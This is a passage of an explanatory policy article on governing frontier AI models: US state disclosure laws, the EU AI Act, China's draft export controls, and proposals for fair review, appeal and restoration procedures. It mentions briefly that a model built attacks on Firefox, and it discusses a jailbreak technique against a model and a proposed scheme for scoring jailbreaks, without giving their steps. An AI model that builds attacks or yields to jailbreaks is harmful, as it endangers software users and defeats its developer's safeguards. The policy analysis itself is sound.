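Several governments require developers to disclose information about safety but not to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for companies the law will cover. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

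| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Submit to annual independent audits |
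| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |

These laws prevent officials from punishing a company by delaying its application, but they let a company disclose a danger and release the model anyway. Companies also report incidents only after they happen, and even New York's 72-hour deadline may be too slow to warn other victims, since GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build each of its attacks on Firefox.

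Under the European law, a developer doesn't need permission to launch a model, but the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall one that poses a serious risk. This could be nearly as effective as a licence for a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, a recall would remove only the official copy and not those already downloaded.

The American state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. De Mooy describes another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combines disclosure with independent audits and security tests.

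### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. The US government, by contrast, treated such access as an export in June.

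Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Because these exports would still need a license, officials could delay the next GLM or Kimi model before its weights came out. If they did so often, attackers and defenders who rely on free Chinese models would wait longer for a substitute. The commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, which makes frequent delays less likely. ChinaTalk reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

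Users outside the United States and China face different risks from the two governments. American officials can switch off a hosted model that a business already depends on. Chinese officials could stop a business from getting the next version of a model, but they cannot switch off weights it has already downloaded.

### What a fair procedure needs

A developer should be able to predict whether officials will review its model. De Mooy suggests publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keeping only the test questions secret, much as encryption rules openly stated key lengths. A threshold for the computing power used in training is easier to apply, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its top category. But developers can improve a model greatly after its first stage of training, so such a threshold should be used only to select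 models for closer testing.

Jailbreaks should also be judged against criteria. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each one on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on what it added to existing tools. The rules for early access should be public too. De Mooy counts about 100 approved organisations and says there are no published rules for joining them.

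Reviews also need a deadline, and De Mooy wants a model's release to go ahead if the deadline passes without a decision. As with a developer's own review dates, that default suits hosted models but not open weights. The government should have to seek a court's permission to keep delaying open weights after the deadline. This would also help meet the free-speech requirements.

In an emergency, officials may need to act within hours, so the steps have to come in a different order. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials first write a finding of broad, continuing harm, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and let the restriction expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. The developer should also get the reasons, with secret details removed. The 12 June letter to Anthropic didn't explain the specific concern, so the company had to guess what to fix.

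Someone other than the officials who imposed a restriction should be able to overturn it. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, make the safety finding, and that the Commerce Department enforce restrictions only on the basis of that finding. The centre is short of money and has no confirmed director, so it would need to grow before taking on this role. Companies might also stop sharing test results with it if those results could be used against them. A right to appeal to a court would add a check from outside the executive branch, provided judges could see the classified evidence.

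Finally, an order to withdraw a model should state the conditions for restoring access. The letter about Fable 5 could have required, for example, that the model block Amazon's technique in 99% of attempts, as confirmed by government testers. Anthropic could then have started on the right repair that evening, and its customers would have had some idea how long the wait would be.
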